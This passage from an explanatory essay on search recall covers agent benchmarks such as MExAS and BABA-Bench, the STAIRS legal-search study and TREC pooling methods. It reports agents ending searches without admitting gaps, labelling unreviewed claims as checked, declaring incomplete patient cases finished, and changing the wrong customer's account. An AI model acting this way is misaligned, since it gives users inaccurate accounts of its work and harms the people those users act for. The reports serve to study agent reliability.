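The researchers then tested for the first-match problem on tau-bench, an existing benchmark of customer-service tasks. They added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the person making the request. When the benchmark's lookup returned the added customer first, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong person's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth.

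Many deployed tools cap the number of records they return. Zhao and colleagues had a Gemini Flash model review the code of 418 lookup tools. Among the capped tools that were not from benchmarks, about two in five gave no sign that more records might exist. Nearly all of these had a cap of ten or more, which makes the cap less of a problem. An agent that knows a tool returns at most ten records can treat a list of six as complete, but if it gets ten, there may be more.

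An agent that uses a top-k memory search can't tell from the length of the list whether it has found everything, because the list is always full. A total count of matches wouldn't help much either, since similarity scores have no natural cutoff for a match. The search shows only that the notes it left out scored lower than the ones it returned.

Even a full list is complete only for the query that produced it. A list of every reservation under "Sophia Silva" leaves out one filed under "S. Silva".

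Agents may also fail to ask for the rest when they can. In logs from one piece of software that connects coding agents to outside services, Petrova and colleagues found no case of an agent asking for the second part of a reply that was too long. Nobody outside the team has checked this finding, and the newest models' behaviour in the lookup tests suggests it may not hold for all agents.

### When the task is to find everything

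In the lookup tests, the three newest models detected a gap when the tool gave a sign of one. In another test of the same models, a sign was always available because they could count the documents they had not read.

In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) gave agents collections of documents and asked them to find every document that met a condition. The ten collections cover fact-checking, programming, law and medicine, and range from 4,676 to 290,956 documents. One task asks for all medical papers that report particular drug reactions. Another asks for every statement contradicted by the passage beside it, such as a claim that Mauritania is officially a "People's Republic" when the passage calls it an Islamic Republic. The researchers built the collections from datasets with existing labels, so each task has a complete answer key. The correct documents make up about 4% to 8% of each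 collection.

GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, and Claude Opus 5.5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each agent did every task ten times, each time on a different random half of the collection, for 100 runs in all. The agents could search the files and write and run programs.

For comparison, the researchers built a simple system that feeds the whole collection to GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, in batches of up to 20 documents, so it never has to decide where to look. They ran it once per task, on half of each collection. The last column below shows the average cost of doing all ten tasks once.

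| System | Recall | Precision | Tokens used, relative to the collection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex | 62.8% | 64.9% | 0.06× | $35.58 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 69.6% | 65.0% | 0.08× | $172.90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 81.9% | 60.9% | 2.56× | $317.17 |
| GPT-6 Luna reading everything | 80.8% | 43.5% | 1.61× | $29.07 |

The simple system found nearly as much as Opus 5.5 for less than a tenth of the cost, and far more than GPT-6.1 Sol for less money. However, more than half of what it returned was wrong according to the answer key. Having a stronger model check the results would cost much less than having that model manage the whole search.

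The precision figures are probably too low for every system. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6.2 Sol review 1,000 documents that the three agents had returned but that were wrong according to the answer key, and it judged 58.5% of them correct. A key that omits valid answers also makes the recall figures less certain.

When given only 100 documents per task, half of them correct, all three agents found about 93% of the correct ones, so difficulty in judging documents was not the main reason they missed some in larger collections. Recall fell as the collections grew. When the agents searched the whole of each collection instead of a tenth of it, recall dropped from 80.0% to 48.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 84.3% to 53.1% for GPT-6 Astra, but only from 84.2% to 81.2% for Opus 5.5.

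### Searching by rule and reading everything

The two Codex agents searched mostly by writing programs. In one run on the full collection of statements and passages, GPT-6.1 Sol first printed 295 of the 290,956 documents. It then wrote rules to catch contradictions, such as a "not" in only one of the two texts, or mismatched numbers or dates. It applied the rules to the whole collection, looked at samples of the matches, adjusted the rules, and returned 3,260 documents.

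About 99% of the documents never appeared in anything the model read. The rules were still useful, since 1,523 of the 2,057 correct answers returned were among the documents the model never saw. But the answer key had 11,638 correct answers, so recall was only 17.7%.

The agent did not read more when the collection was larger. GPT-6.1 Sol saw at least half the distinctive text of 4,510 documents when given a quarter of this collection, but of only 1,338 documents when given all of it.

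A search rule can miss cases its writer didn't anticipate. In the programming task, agents had to find submissions that an online judge had rejected. GPT-6.1 Sol ran the programs on the sample tests in each problem description and investigated those that failed. Of the 305 rejected programs, 221 pass every sample test and fail only on hidden ones, and the agent missed 197 of those 221. In a fact-checking run, GPT-6 Astra looked for claims containing words absent from the evidence. This rule missed a claim with two reviewers' ratings swapped, because both numbers were in the evidence.

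In 99 of its 100 runs, Opus 5.5 started sub-agents, separate model sessions that each work on part of a job, usually to do the reading. The median was 56.5 sub-agents per run. The researchers limited these to a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, to save money. On the same full collection of statements and passages, Opus 5.5 split the documents into 179 chunks, had sub-agents label every record, and reached 79.7% recall.

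When everything was read, the difficult step became combining the results, which Opus 5.5 did. The sub-agents marked 5,161 records as contradictions they were unsure about. Opus 5.5 looked at 30 of these, judged about 23 to be real, and kept all 5,161. According to the key, only 26.4% of the 5,161 were correct. Keeping them raised recall from 68.0% to 79.7% but cut precision from 67.5% to 54.9%.

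### Whether the model or the method explains the difference

Opus 5.5 differs from the Codex agents in its model, software and search method, and Haiku 5.5 did most of its reading, so comparing the agents doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference. The simple GPT-6 Luna system helps to separate these factors. It reached 80.8% recall with an OpenAI model weaker than either of the two in Codex, so the Codex agents' lower recall can't be explained by OpenAI's models being unable to recognise the answers.

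Results for individual tasks also point to the method, with exceptions. The next table covers the half-size collections. "Read" is the share of documents with at least half of their distinctive text shown to the model, including any sub-agents.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra: read | GPT-6 Astra: recall | Opus 5.5: read | Opus 5.5: recall | GPT-6 Luna: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in clinical notes | 82% | 95.8% | 100% | 96.7% | 95.6% |
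| Contract clauses | 54% | 91.2% | 79% | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| Contradicted statements | 4.3% | 26.0% | 91% | 75.4% | 81.8% |
| Rejected programs | 8.0% | 78.4% | 96% | 95.6% | 78.7% |
| Wrong summaries of cited court rulings | 2.9% | 33.6% | 81% | 34.2% | 56.0% |
| Drug reactions in medical papers | 0.1% | 76.2% | 1.9% | 78.1% | 73.8% |

When both agents read most of a small collection, they found about the same amount. The gap was largest for contradicted statements, where GPT-6 Astra relied on rules and Opus 5.5 had nearly everything read. We would expect this pattern if the search method caused the difference.

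The last two rows don't fit as well. For the court rulings, Opus 5.5's sub-agents read most of the collection, but Opus 5.5 found no more than GPT-6 Astra did with rules. GPT-6 Luna did better there, so the choice of reader seems to matter. For the drug reactions, Opus 5.5 also fell back on keyword screening, and both agents found more than three-quarters of the answers after reading very little. This may be because a medical paper about kidney injury is likely to use a recognisable term for it, whereas a contradiction has no fixed vocabulary.

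Reading is not always necessary or sufficient to find the answers. An agent that has read 3% of a collection might have found a third of the answers or three-quarters of them, and it can't tell which from the answers it has.

### What the agents disclosed when they stopped

Zhang and colleagues checked the final message of each of the 300 runs to see whether the agent acknowledged that it might have missed something.

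| Agent | Said the result might be incomplete | Mentioned only a limitation of the method | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6 | 0 | 94 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72 | 27 | 1 |

In 184 of the 200 Codex runs, the message contained no acknowledgement. In some of those runs there were few omissions to acknowledge, because recall was above 90% on the contract clauses and the clinical notes. Without those two tasks, the count is still 144 of 160.

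The 16 exceptions came from two tasks. Fourteen were among the 20 Codex runs on the contradicted statements, the largest collection and the one with the lowest recall. In one of these, the agent disclosed that "only 6,150 of 145,478 records were individually reviewed". The other two were on a fact-checking task. No agent acknowledged a gap in the 20 runs on the court rulings, although GPT-6.1 Sol found only 24.0% of the answers there and GPT-6 Astra only 33.6%. The Codex agents can evidently report a gap, but they mostly did so on the largest collection.

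One objection is that the prompts printed in the paper don't ask for a statement of coverage. They instruct the agent to read a question file, answer it, and write a list of record IDs to an answer file, and a bare list of IDs has no room for such a statement. The Codex agents therefore broke no instruction by leaving it out, and the audit can't show what they would have reported if asked. Adding one sentence to the prompt might change the result a great deal.

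But the objection has limits. The questions asked for "every" matching document, so a user would reasonably assume the list was meant to be complete. All three agents could write free text in their closing message, and Opus 5.5, given the same wording, usually included a warning there without being asked.

The instructions may also have included more than the paper prints. Early in one fact-checking run, GPT-6 Astra noted that the question required a second file with an entry for every claim. Its program marked each claim it had not reviewed as "not refuted", with a confidence between 0.72 and 0.9 based on shared words. On average, those confidences were not too high, since 96% of the claims in that collection were in fact not refuted. But a user who opened the file could only guess that 0.9 meant no model had judged the claim. The run missed 404 answers, 269 of which had never reached the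 model.

The difference in disclosure is harder to explain than the difference in recall. The GPT-6 Luna system wrote no closing messages, so it offers no comparison. Opus 5.5 might be more inclined to mention gaps, Claude Code's built-in instructions might encourage it, or the sub-agents' many "unsure" labels might have prompted the warnings. Running Opus 5.5 in Codex and the OpenAI models in Claude Code would help to separate these explanations, but the study didn't do so. Having more gaps to report doesn't explain the difference, since the agent that warned the most also read the most.

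Agents also stop early and report success in tasks other than document search. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that pursue cases on behalf of patients. Of 1,053 runs that ended with required work undone, 744 (71%) ended because the agent declared itself finished, and 219 because it reached the limit on actions. Reviewers who didn't know the outcomes judged that 717 of the agents' closing summaries clearly claimed the case was complete, but 233 of those cases (32%) were incomplete. The first two reviewers agreed only moderately on how to label the summaries, so the exact share is uncertain.

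A warning that results may be incomplete can also mislead. In a run on the full set of programs, outside the audited 100, Opus 5.5 listed 501 as rejected and said the true number was "likely somewhat higher". The online judge had rejected 305. The list included 294 of those and 207 programs that the judge had accepted.

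## Why searchers overestimate what they have found

People also stop searching too early and believe they have nearly everything. The classic study, Blair and Maron's *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985), tested how well two experienced lawyers could find the documents they needed for a lawsuit using STAIRS, IBM's text-search software. The lawyers believed they had found more than 75% of the relevant documents for each request, but on average they had found about 20%.

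### Two lawyers and 40,000 documents

Looking back at the study in *STAIRS Redux*, Blair (1996) reports that the lawyers' client was defending a $237 million suit over the construction of San Francisco's Bay Area Rapid Transit system. The database covered just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages on paper. STAIRS returned every document that matched a Boolean query, which joins words with "and", "or" and "not".

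The two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case turned the requests into queries, ran the searches, and sent copies of the results to the lawyer who had made the request. The lawyer marked each document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for more searches as often as necessary. Many queries went through ten or more revisions. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that they were satisfied, meaning they believed it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. The lawyers had set that threshold as the minimum they needed to defend the case.

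Blair and Maron calculated precision and recall for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. The lawyers' judgements gave them precision directly, but for recall they also had to estimate how many relevant documents the searches had missed.

### Looking for the missed documents

The researchers would have learned very little from a random sample of the whole database. A typical request had 100 to 200 relevant documents among the 40,000, so a sample of 500 unretrieved documents would contain only one or two relevant ones. They drew a sample of this kind as a control and found no relevant documents in it.

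They therefore sampled from parts of the database that were close to the lawyers' queries. If a query required the words A, B, C and D, they looked at documents that contained A, B and C but not D, then at those with A, B and D but not C, and so on. Four words give 14 such groups, which don't overlap and contain nothing that the original query retrieved. The researchers also added synonyms to the queries to widen the groups.

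They sent random samples from these groups to the lawyers, who judged them without knowing that they weren't ordinary search results. The researchers also sent some batches more than once. The lawyers sometimes changed a document's grade, but never from relevant to irrelevant or the reverse.

Apart from sampling error, the published recall figures are upper bounds, because this method does not count relevant documents outside the nearby groups. Suppose a search found 30 relevant documents and the samples suggest another 120 in the nearby groups. Estimated recall is then 30/150, or 20%. If there are 50 more relevant documents elsewhere in the database, true recall is 30/200, or 15%.

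### High precision and low recall

Average precision was 79.0% and average recall was 20.0%. Only one of the 40 searches reached the lawyers' 75% threshold, with recall of 78.7%.

The searches did better on vital documents, the study's closest equivalent to decisive records. The lawyers wanted every vital document, but *Full Text Retrieval* (Blair, 1986) reports that recall for these averaged 48.2%. That average excludes 13 requests for which neither the searches nor the samples found a vital document.

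In nine of the 40 searches, every document retrieved was relevant, but recall averaged less than 10% and never exceeded 19%. The search with the lowest precision, 19.6%, had recall of 50%. Its results would have looked poor to the lawyer, with about four irrelevant documents for every relevant one, but it found a much larger share of the relevant documents.

### Why the lawyers didn't notice

According to Blair and Maron, the lawyers overestimated recall because they could judge precision from the documents in front of them but could not see how many relevant documents they had missed. Two of the searches had precision of 99% and 100%, so their results would have looked equally good, but recall was 78.7% in one and 2.8% in the other.

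Blair connects this to the "fallacy of abundance," a term the information scientist Don Swanson used in 1960. In a large collection, almost any reasonable query finds something useful, and finding so much makes searchers think they have missed little.

The researchers checked whether the lawyers had simply mistaken precision for recall. Precision averaged 85% when the lawyers accepted the first set of results and 79% over all requests, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The lawyers also asked for more searching after some batches with precision as high as 100%, and ended other searches satisfied even though precision had fallen sharply. Blair concluded in 1986 that the error was "more complex than just a confusion of Recall and Precision".

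The lawyers couldn't see the documents they had missed, which explains why nothing corrected their belief that they had passed 75%, but not why they formed it. The study also has no open-ended estimates from them. They signed off against a threshold they had chosen in advance, so we don't know whether they would have guessed 76% or 95%.

The lawyers and paralegals overestimated what they had found even though they had selected the documents for the database themselves, over about a year. At times, the lawyers said they remembered more relevant documents than a search had found. They kept searching and always finished convinced that they had enough. Blair's explanation is that they remembered the gist of the documents but not the exact wording, and STAIRS could only search for wording.

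### The words nobody thought of

For one request, about an accident, the paralegals searched for "accident" together with the names of the people and organisations involved. Blair and Maron later found relevant documents that called it an "event", "incident", "situation", "problem" or "difficulty", often without any of the names. One set of minutes opened with "We all know why we're here". Critics tended to write "accident", while people who might have been to blame preferred phrases such as "unfortunate situation".

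In another search, the researchers started from the phrase "trap correction" and found that other documents called the same thing the "wire warp" or the "shunt correction system". Its inventor called it the "Roman circle method", and people in a city that had tested it called it the "air truck". The researchers spent more than 40 hours following this trail and stopped only because they ran out of time.

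The paralegals couldn't solve the problem with broader queries, because a single common word could return more than 10,000 documents. They had to require more words to get a manageable number, and each added word excluded some relevant documents.

Blair and Maron illustrate the effect with invented probabilities for a query that requires two words:

| | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the searcher uses the word | 0.6 | 0.5 |
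| Chance that a relevant document contains it | 0.7 | 0.6 |

If all four events are independent, the chance that the searcher uses both words and a relevant document contains both is

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126

or about 13%. With five words and a probability of 0.7 throughout, the result is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%.

Blair and Maron describe these results as recall, which makes the problem look worse than it is. Once a searcher has chosen both words, the query's expected recall is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The 13% also includes the chance that the searcher never tries this pair, in which case a different query might retrieve the document. The lawyers' final results also combined many queries, and the events aren't independent, because words that describe the same subject tend to occur together. The calculation shows why adding required words lowers recall, but it can't predict the recall of a whole search.

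### Whether the searchers were to blame

STAIRS could have retrieved almost any set of documents with the right query, so the fault could lie with the people who wrote the queries. Roitblat (2007), in *Search and Information Retrieval Science*, interprets the result as their failure to anticipate the documents' wording rather than a fault in the computer's matching.

Blair and Maron reply that this is like ordering a lock, receiving a combination lock, and being told by the maker that finding the combination is your problem. They did find many of the missing combinations of search terms, but they had more than 40 years of relevant experience between them and sometimes spent over 40 hours on a request. Even so, they thought they might have found fewer than half of the missed documents.

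There is little sign that these searchers were unusually bad. Blair reported in 1996 that IBM brought potential customers to watch them demonstrate STAIRS. When a lawyer searched directly on five of the requests, average recall was 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals, but the difference was not significant. Who was to blame also matters little for the study of omissions, because the relevant documents were in the database and the lawyers wrongly believed they had found most of them.

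### Whether a better system or another collection would have done better

Blair's 1996 paper reports that STAIRS had five formulas for ranking documents, but none produced an order that correlated significantly with the lawyers' judgements. Its thesaurus took an engineer 18 months to build and didn't lead to a single additional relevant document. Boolean search is old technology, though, and a system that ranked documents better might have found more.

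The ranking result is weaker evidence than it looks, because STAIRS ranked only the documents that a Boolean query had already retrieved. Its formulas could reorder those documents but couldn't find ones the query had missed, whereas a modern retriever that scores the whole store can find them.

The study also covers only one collection, from one lawsuit. Blair argues that 20% was closer to a best case, because few searchers know their documents so well. He cites a study by Dabney that found similarly poor results in databases of court decisions. But he accepts that recall would probably be higher for newspaper articles, which reliably include names and dates.

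Blair's 1986 paper explains that editors usually entered only what they considered the most significant parts of each document, so the database held a little over 100,000 of the 350,000 pages. The lawyers judged relevance from the paper originals, so some documents may have been hard to find because the relevant passage had never been entered, which would be a writing failure rather than a retrieval failure.

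### Salton's reply

Salton (1986), in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems*, accepts the figures but disputes what they imply, arguing that 20% recall with about 75% precision is typical of working systems, and even good.

The main comparison for STAIRS is Medlars, a medical literature service where experts had indexed the documents by hand. In a test with about 300 queries on more than 700,000 documents, average recall was 58% and precision 50%. Narrow queries gave 19% recall and 80% precision, almost the same as STAIRS. Broad queries gave 89% recall and 20% precision, but users had to look through 500 to 600 documents. On this view, STAIRS was a normal system, but the lawyers used it in a way that favored precision when they needed high recall.

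Salton also objects that Blair and Maron recommended manual indexing without testing it. In a NASA test on 44,000 documents, searching titles and abstracts achieved 78% recall, compared with 56% for manual indexing.

These comparisons depend on how thoroughly each study searched for missed documents. A careless search finds few of them, so the system's recall appears high. Blair's 1986 paper cites Swanson's argument that the Medlars test measured recall with a biased method. The 1996 paper refers readers to Blair and Maron's 1990 response for detailed answers to Salton.

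Salton's criticism of the case for manual indexing seems fair, since the STAIRS study did not compare its searches with manual indexing. But the lawyers still overestimated how much they had found. If 20% recall is normal for searches with high precision, other people who judge a search by its results may be making the same mistake.

### Later evidence on estimates of recall

The claim that lawyers overestimate their recall is now common, but much of its support comes from one study, Blair and Maron's, which involved two lawyers. In *Evaluation of Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, Oard, Baron and colleagues (2010) write that past research shows lawyers "greatly overestimate their true rate of recall", and they describe Blair and Maron's study in support.

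*Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2010) reports a later test that compared estimated with measured recall, though the estimates came from software. Eight teams searched 685,592 emails and attachments from the bankrupt energy company Enron. For each of eight requests, the teams received examples of relevant and irrelevant documents and had to estimate the probability that each document in the collection was relevant. The estimated recall for the top 20,000 documents is the sum of their probabilities divided by the sum for the whole collection.

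The table shows averages over the eight requests for some of the 20 submissions.

| Team | Measured recall | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| Xerox (most accurate of its two best rankings) | 49.8% | 51.7% |
| Open Text (one of three) | 43.9% | 68.8% |
| Backstop and Cleary Gottlieb (one of three) | 42.5% | 8.0% |
| Democritus University of Thrace (all three) | 29.9% | 43.0%, 69.5% and 86.5% |

Thirteen submissions overestimated their recall and seven underestimated it. The three from Democritus University had identical recall on every request but very different estimates, so ranking quality did not determine how accurate the estimate was. Cormack and colleagues conclude that the systems were "particularly poor" at helping users decide when to stop.

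The measured figures have errors too, because they rely on samples. For one submission, measured recall on one request was slightly above 100% at a higher cutoff. But sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 8.0% and 42.5%.

The test suggests that overestimation isn't inevitable. Software can overestimate or underestimate, and Xerox's estimates were close at every cutoff reported. The test did not measure what people believe when they look at a page of good results.

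### How far the comparison with agents holds

An agent can't see its recall either. Its results are often mixed, as they were in Yuan and colleagues' tests, whereas the lawyers' were usually excellent. But the agent can't infer from mixed results that it missed something, because a top-k list is always full. If only one of five records is relevant, the search may have missed others, or the store may have held only one relevant record.

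The arithmetic for required words applies when a coding agent searches files for several words at once. It doesn't apply to BM25 or embedding search, because neither excludes a record for lacking one word. These ranked searches lose records at the top-k cutoff instead. Embeddings would probably connect "accident" with "incident", but they would have more trouble with minutes that never name the subject.

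The STAIRS results suggest that repeatedly revising a query won't help much on its own, even though an agent can do it in seconds and the lawyers had to wait for paralegals and photocopies. Recall was 23.9% for the roughly 30% of requests that went through substantial revisions, which was not significantly different from the overall average. Similarly, most of the extra searches by the agents that Liu and Zhu studied added no new evidence.

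The lawyers couldn't reread 350,000 pages for every request, but a language model could come close. The average STAIRS record had about 10,000 characters, so the whole database held about 400 million characters, or roughly 100 million tokens. Reading it all once at $5 per million tokens would cost about $500, which is little for a $237 million lawsuit. Blair and Maron's study took six months and cost nearly half a million dollars. The model would still make mistakes (in *MExAS*, a cheap model that read everything missed about a fifth of the answers), but its misses would no longer depend on whether a searcher guessed the authors' vocabulary.

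The STAIRS lawyers set the standard, read the results and decided when to stop. An agent's user often does none of these things. The woman who asked for a boiler service saw only the confirmation, so she had less reason than the lawyers to wonder what the search had missed. It is unclear whether the agent believed anything about its recall, but its confident answer could still mislead her about it. To compare agents directly with the lawyers, researchers would have to ask the agents what share of the relevant records they think they have found. The *MExAS* audit recorded only whether agents mentioned a gap.

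The city of San Francisco, the other side in the lawsuit, was in a position more like hers. The company persuaded the city that it had better control of the evidence, and Blair lists this among the reasons the city settled. The city settled before Blair and Maron measured how much the searches missed.

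## Counting omissions with test collections

Blair and Maron measured recall after the lawyers had finished searching, but retrieval researchers more often measure it before anyone depends on the results. They build a test collection, a set of documents and questions for which they already know which documents are relevant to each question, and run search systems on it. They can then calculate recall by counting how many of the relevant documents each system finds.

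### The Cranfield design

Cyril Cleverdon, the librarian at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, developed the method in the 1950s and 1960s. Like later ones, his second test collection had a fixed set of documents, a fixed set of questions, and a list of the documents relevant to each question. It held 1,400 documents, mostly abstracts in aeronautics. Researchers supplied the 221 questions by writing down the problem behind one of their recent papers, and they rated the relevance of the works they had cited. Students then checked every document against every question, about 309,000 pairs, and asked the researchers to judge any other documents that looked relevant.

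*Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008) describes a shortcut used in an earlier Cranfield test. Each question came from a single document in the collection, and a search succeeded if it found that document. The testers also looked for the cause of each miss, which took one to two hours per case, and attributed 60% of the misses to indexing, the way people had described the documents when filing them. The nearest equivalent to indexing in an agent's memory is the writing stage.

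### Pooling the results of many systems

Checking every document against every question is impractical for large collections. One widely used collection has about 528,000 documents. Judging all of them for 50 questions would require about 26 million decisions. At two decisions a minute, one person would need more than 100 working years.

Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed a less laborious method, pooling, in 1975. The US standards agency NIST has used it since 1992 at its Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups run their systems on the same questions. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) describes how the organisers merge the top documents from each system's list, traditionally the top 100, into a pool. Assessors judge every document in the pool, and the organisers treat all others as irrelevant. In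 TREC's first eight years, pools averaged 1,464 documents per question, so judging 50 questions took about 75 working days.

Treating unjudged notes as irrelevant can hide omissions. Suppose a woman asks what has gone wrong with her heating over the years, and 12 of her notes describe a problem. A team runs three retrievers and pools the top ten notes from each. She judges the pool and finds eight relevant notes. All three retrievers missed the other four, including one that reads "Children slept in their coats again."

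Retriever A found six of the eight relevant notes in the pool, so the team reports recall of 75%. Its true recall is 6/12, or 50%, because the pool is missing four other relevant notes. Later the team tries a new retriever, D, which finds five of the pooled notes and three of the missing ones.

| Retriever | Relevant notes found | Recall against the pool | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6/8 = 75% | 6/12 = 50% |
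| D | 8 | 5/8 = 63% | 8/12 = 67% |

D is the better retriever, but it looks worse when scored against the pool because nobody judged its three extra finds, so they count as errors. *A Framework for Evaluating the Retrieval Effectiveness of Search Engines* uses the term "relative recall" for recall measured against pooled results.

### How much the pools missed

Donna Harman, who ran TREC in its early years, tested this by having assessors also judge documents ranked 101 to 200. They found a further 11% of relevant documents in one year's collection and 21% in the next. In 1998 Justin Zobel fitted a curve to the number of relevant documents found at each depth, extended it to depth 500, and estimated that pools that deep would contain roughly twice as many relevant documents as pools of depth 100. If so, a system credited with 60% recall might really have had about 30%.

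Zobel also tested whether the gaps made comparisons unfair. For each system, he deleted the relevant documents that only that system had contributed, then rescored it as if it had never taken part. Buckley and colleagues report that scores changed by an average of 0.5% on one collection and 2.2% on another. The pools were therefore fairly reliable for ranking systems, even though they overstated recall.

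NIST also reports in a summary that the missing documents were spread roughly evenly across systems but very unevenly across questions. An average correction would therefore be too large for some questions and far too small for others. In slides defending the Cranfield approach, NIST says the approach is meant to compare systems, so its scores are relative rather than absolute. Relative scores are enough for choosing between two retrievers, but a team that wants to know how often its agent misses decisive records needs an absolute figure.

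### Omissions that every system shares

Zobel's test can't reveal documents that all the systems missed, because deleting one system's contributions doesn't add those documents to the pool. Buckley and colleagues found evidence of such a gap in a TREC collection of about a million news stories. One of the fifty sets of results that contributed to the pool came from a system that built its queries from words in documents already judged relevant in an older collection, instead of relying on the words in the question's title. It contributed 2,750 documents, of which 405 were relevant and appeared in none of the other 49 sets.

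That system was only average overall. If it had not contributed to the pool, its score would have dropped by nearly a quarter, from 0.266 to 0.202, because the unusual documents it found would have counted as irrelevant.

The likely cause is that documents containing the title words crowd out relevant documents with other wording. Most systems rank documents with the title words first, and a larger collection has more of them to fill the pool. In the older, smaller collection, a title word appeared on average in 59% of the known relevant documents. For the same questions in the newer collection, the figure was 72%. In TREC's collections of 25 million web pages, it was about 89%, although different questions and kinds of document account for some of that difference.

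In *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on IR Metrics*, Lu, Moffat and Culpepper found much larger effects in two web collections. They removed everything contributed by one research group at a time and rescored that group's results. On an older collection of mostly news stories, with the pool cut to the top ten documents from each list, the group's average precision (a standard score explained below) fell by about 4%. On the web collections, it fell by 49% and 43%, even though the pools were deeper, at 12 and 20 documents per list, so shallow pooling alone doesn't explain the losses. A retriever first tested after the judging could lose nearly half its score because it found documents that nobody had judged.

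The same problem can arise in memory stores, although they are smaller than the web. If a team pools the results of three embedding models for a request about lilies, a note about a cat may be missing from all three lists, and the team would then record no omission.

### Scoring with incomplete judgments

Some measures reduce the harm from missing judgments. Most of them are based on average precision, which averages the precision at the rank of each relevant document, counting zero for any that the system didn't retrieve. If a question has three relevant documents and a system retrieves only two of them, at ranks 1 and 4, the score is (1 + 2/4 + 0)/3, or 0.5. Averaging this score over all questions gives mean average precision, which is the score in the example from Buckley and colleagues.

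In *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, Buckley and Voorhees (2004) proposed a measure called bpref that ignores unjudged documents. It counts how often a system ranks documents judged irrelevant above documents judged relevant:

bpref = (1/R) Σ (1 − nᵣ/R)

R is the number of documents judged relevant, and the sum runs over them. For each relevant document r, nᵣ is the number of documents judged irrelevant that rank above it, counting only the first R of them. Suppose R is 3 and the system returns seven documents in the order relevant, unjudged, irrelevant, relevant, unjudged, irrelevant, relevant. The three relevant documents have 0, 1 and 2 irrelevant ones above them, so they contribute 1, 2/3 and 1/3, and bpref is their average, 0.67. Removing the unjudged documents would not change the score.

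Buckley and Voorhees tested bpref by deleting relevance judgments at random and checking whether it still ranked systems in the same order. They compared the orders using a correlation that is 1 when they are identical, and treated orders with a correlation above 0.9 as equivalent. For a variant of bpref suited to questions with few relevant documents, the correlation stayed above 0.9 until about half the judgments were gone in one collection and about three-quarters in another. The correlation for average precision fell sooner.

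Inferred average precision, which Yilmaz and Aslam describe in *Inferred AP*, estimates the score itself from a random sample of the pool. For a relevant document at rank k, the expected precision is

1/k + ((k − 1)/k) × (d/(k − 1)) × (r/(r + n))

where d is the number of documents above rank k that are in the pool, and r and n are the numbers of those that assessors sampled and judged relevant and irrelevant. Suppose a relevant document is at rank 10, six of the nine above it are in the pool, and assessors sampled three of the six and found two relevant. The estimate is 0.1 + 0.9 × (6/9) × (2/3), or 0.5. (The published version adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) With 10% of the judgments in one TREC collection, the typical error in mean average precision was 0.027, compared with 0.148 when bpref stood in for it.

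Neither measure can recover the note about the children's coats. Buckley and Voorhees deleted judgments at random, but real pools miss documents for systematic reasons. Yilmaz and Aslam's formula counts every document outside the pool as irrelevant, so it estimates the score a fully judged pool would give. Lu and colleagues describe a more cautious method that scores unjudged documents first as irrelevant, then as relevant, and reports the range. The range is usually very wide for measures that depend on the total number of relevant documents.

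### When judges disagree

Even a complete set of judgments depends on who made them. In the 1950s, two groups searched the same 15,000 documents for 98 requests, and each judged the results. After trying to reconcile their lists, they agreed on only 30.9%, and the comparison failed. According to Saracevic, later test builders concluded from this that they should never use more than one judge.

In Saracevic's review of later studies, the overlap between judges is typically around 30%, rising to 80% or more with expert judges under laboratory conditions. But the order of systems hardly changes when a different person's judgments are used. Voorhees compared 33 retrieval methods in one TREC collection and 74 in another, and found the rankings stable even though the judges' lists of relevant documents overlapped by only 30% and 33%.

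That stability applies to averages over many questions, while results for individual questions vary a good deal depending on who judges relevance. Voorhees also later found that the systems best at finding highly relevant documents were not always best at finding relevant documents in general. Both exceptions are important for agent memory, where one decisive record can matter more than ten loosely relevant ones.

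### Language models as judges

Language models can now make relevance judgments cheaply, but their judgments agree only moderately with people's. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) measured agreement with TREC's assessors using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The re-ranking models it tested reached 0.425 on one recent collection and 0.394 on another. They matched or beat UMBRELA, a leading language-model judge, in about 40% of comparisons.

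*Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) used a similar scale and found agreement between 0.33 and 0.55, depending on the model and the prompt. Larger models and reasoning models were not consistently better. The models applied different thresholds for counting a document as relevant, but they ranked search systems in a similar order.

Recall depends directly on where a judge sets that threshold. In the earlier example of the woman's house expenses, the retriever returned ten notes, including eight of the 40 relevant ones, so precision was 80% and recall was 20%. A more lenient judge might mark 60 notes relevant, including all ten retrieved. For the same search, precision would then rise to 100% and recall would fall to 17%.

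Wording can also mislead model judges, as Alaofi and colleagues showed in a 2024 paper whose title includes "Best Café near Me; This Paper Is Perfectly Relevant". A judge influenced by words that the query and record share favours the records that retrievers already find easily.

In a small memory store, a model can judge every record, so no pool is needed. Five hundred notes of 100 tokens each total 50,000 tokens, which cost about 25 cents per question at $5 per million. The remaining errors come from the model's judgments. A model that doesn't connect lilies with cats will mark a note about a cat as irrelevant to a question about lilies, even when it reads the note.

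### Evidence labels in memory benchmarks

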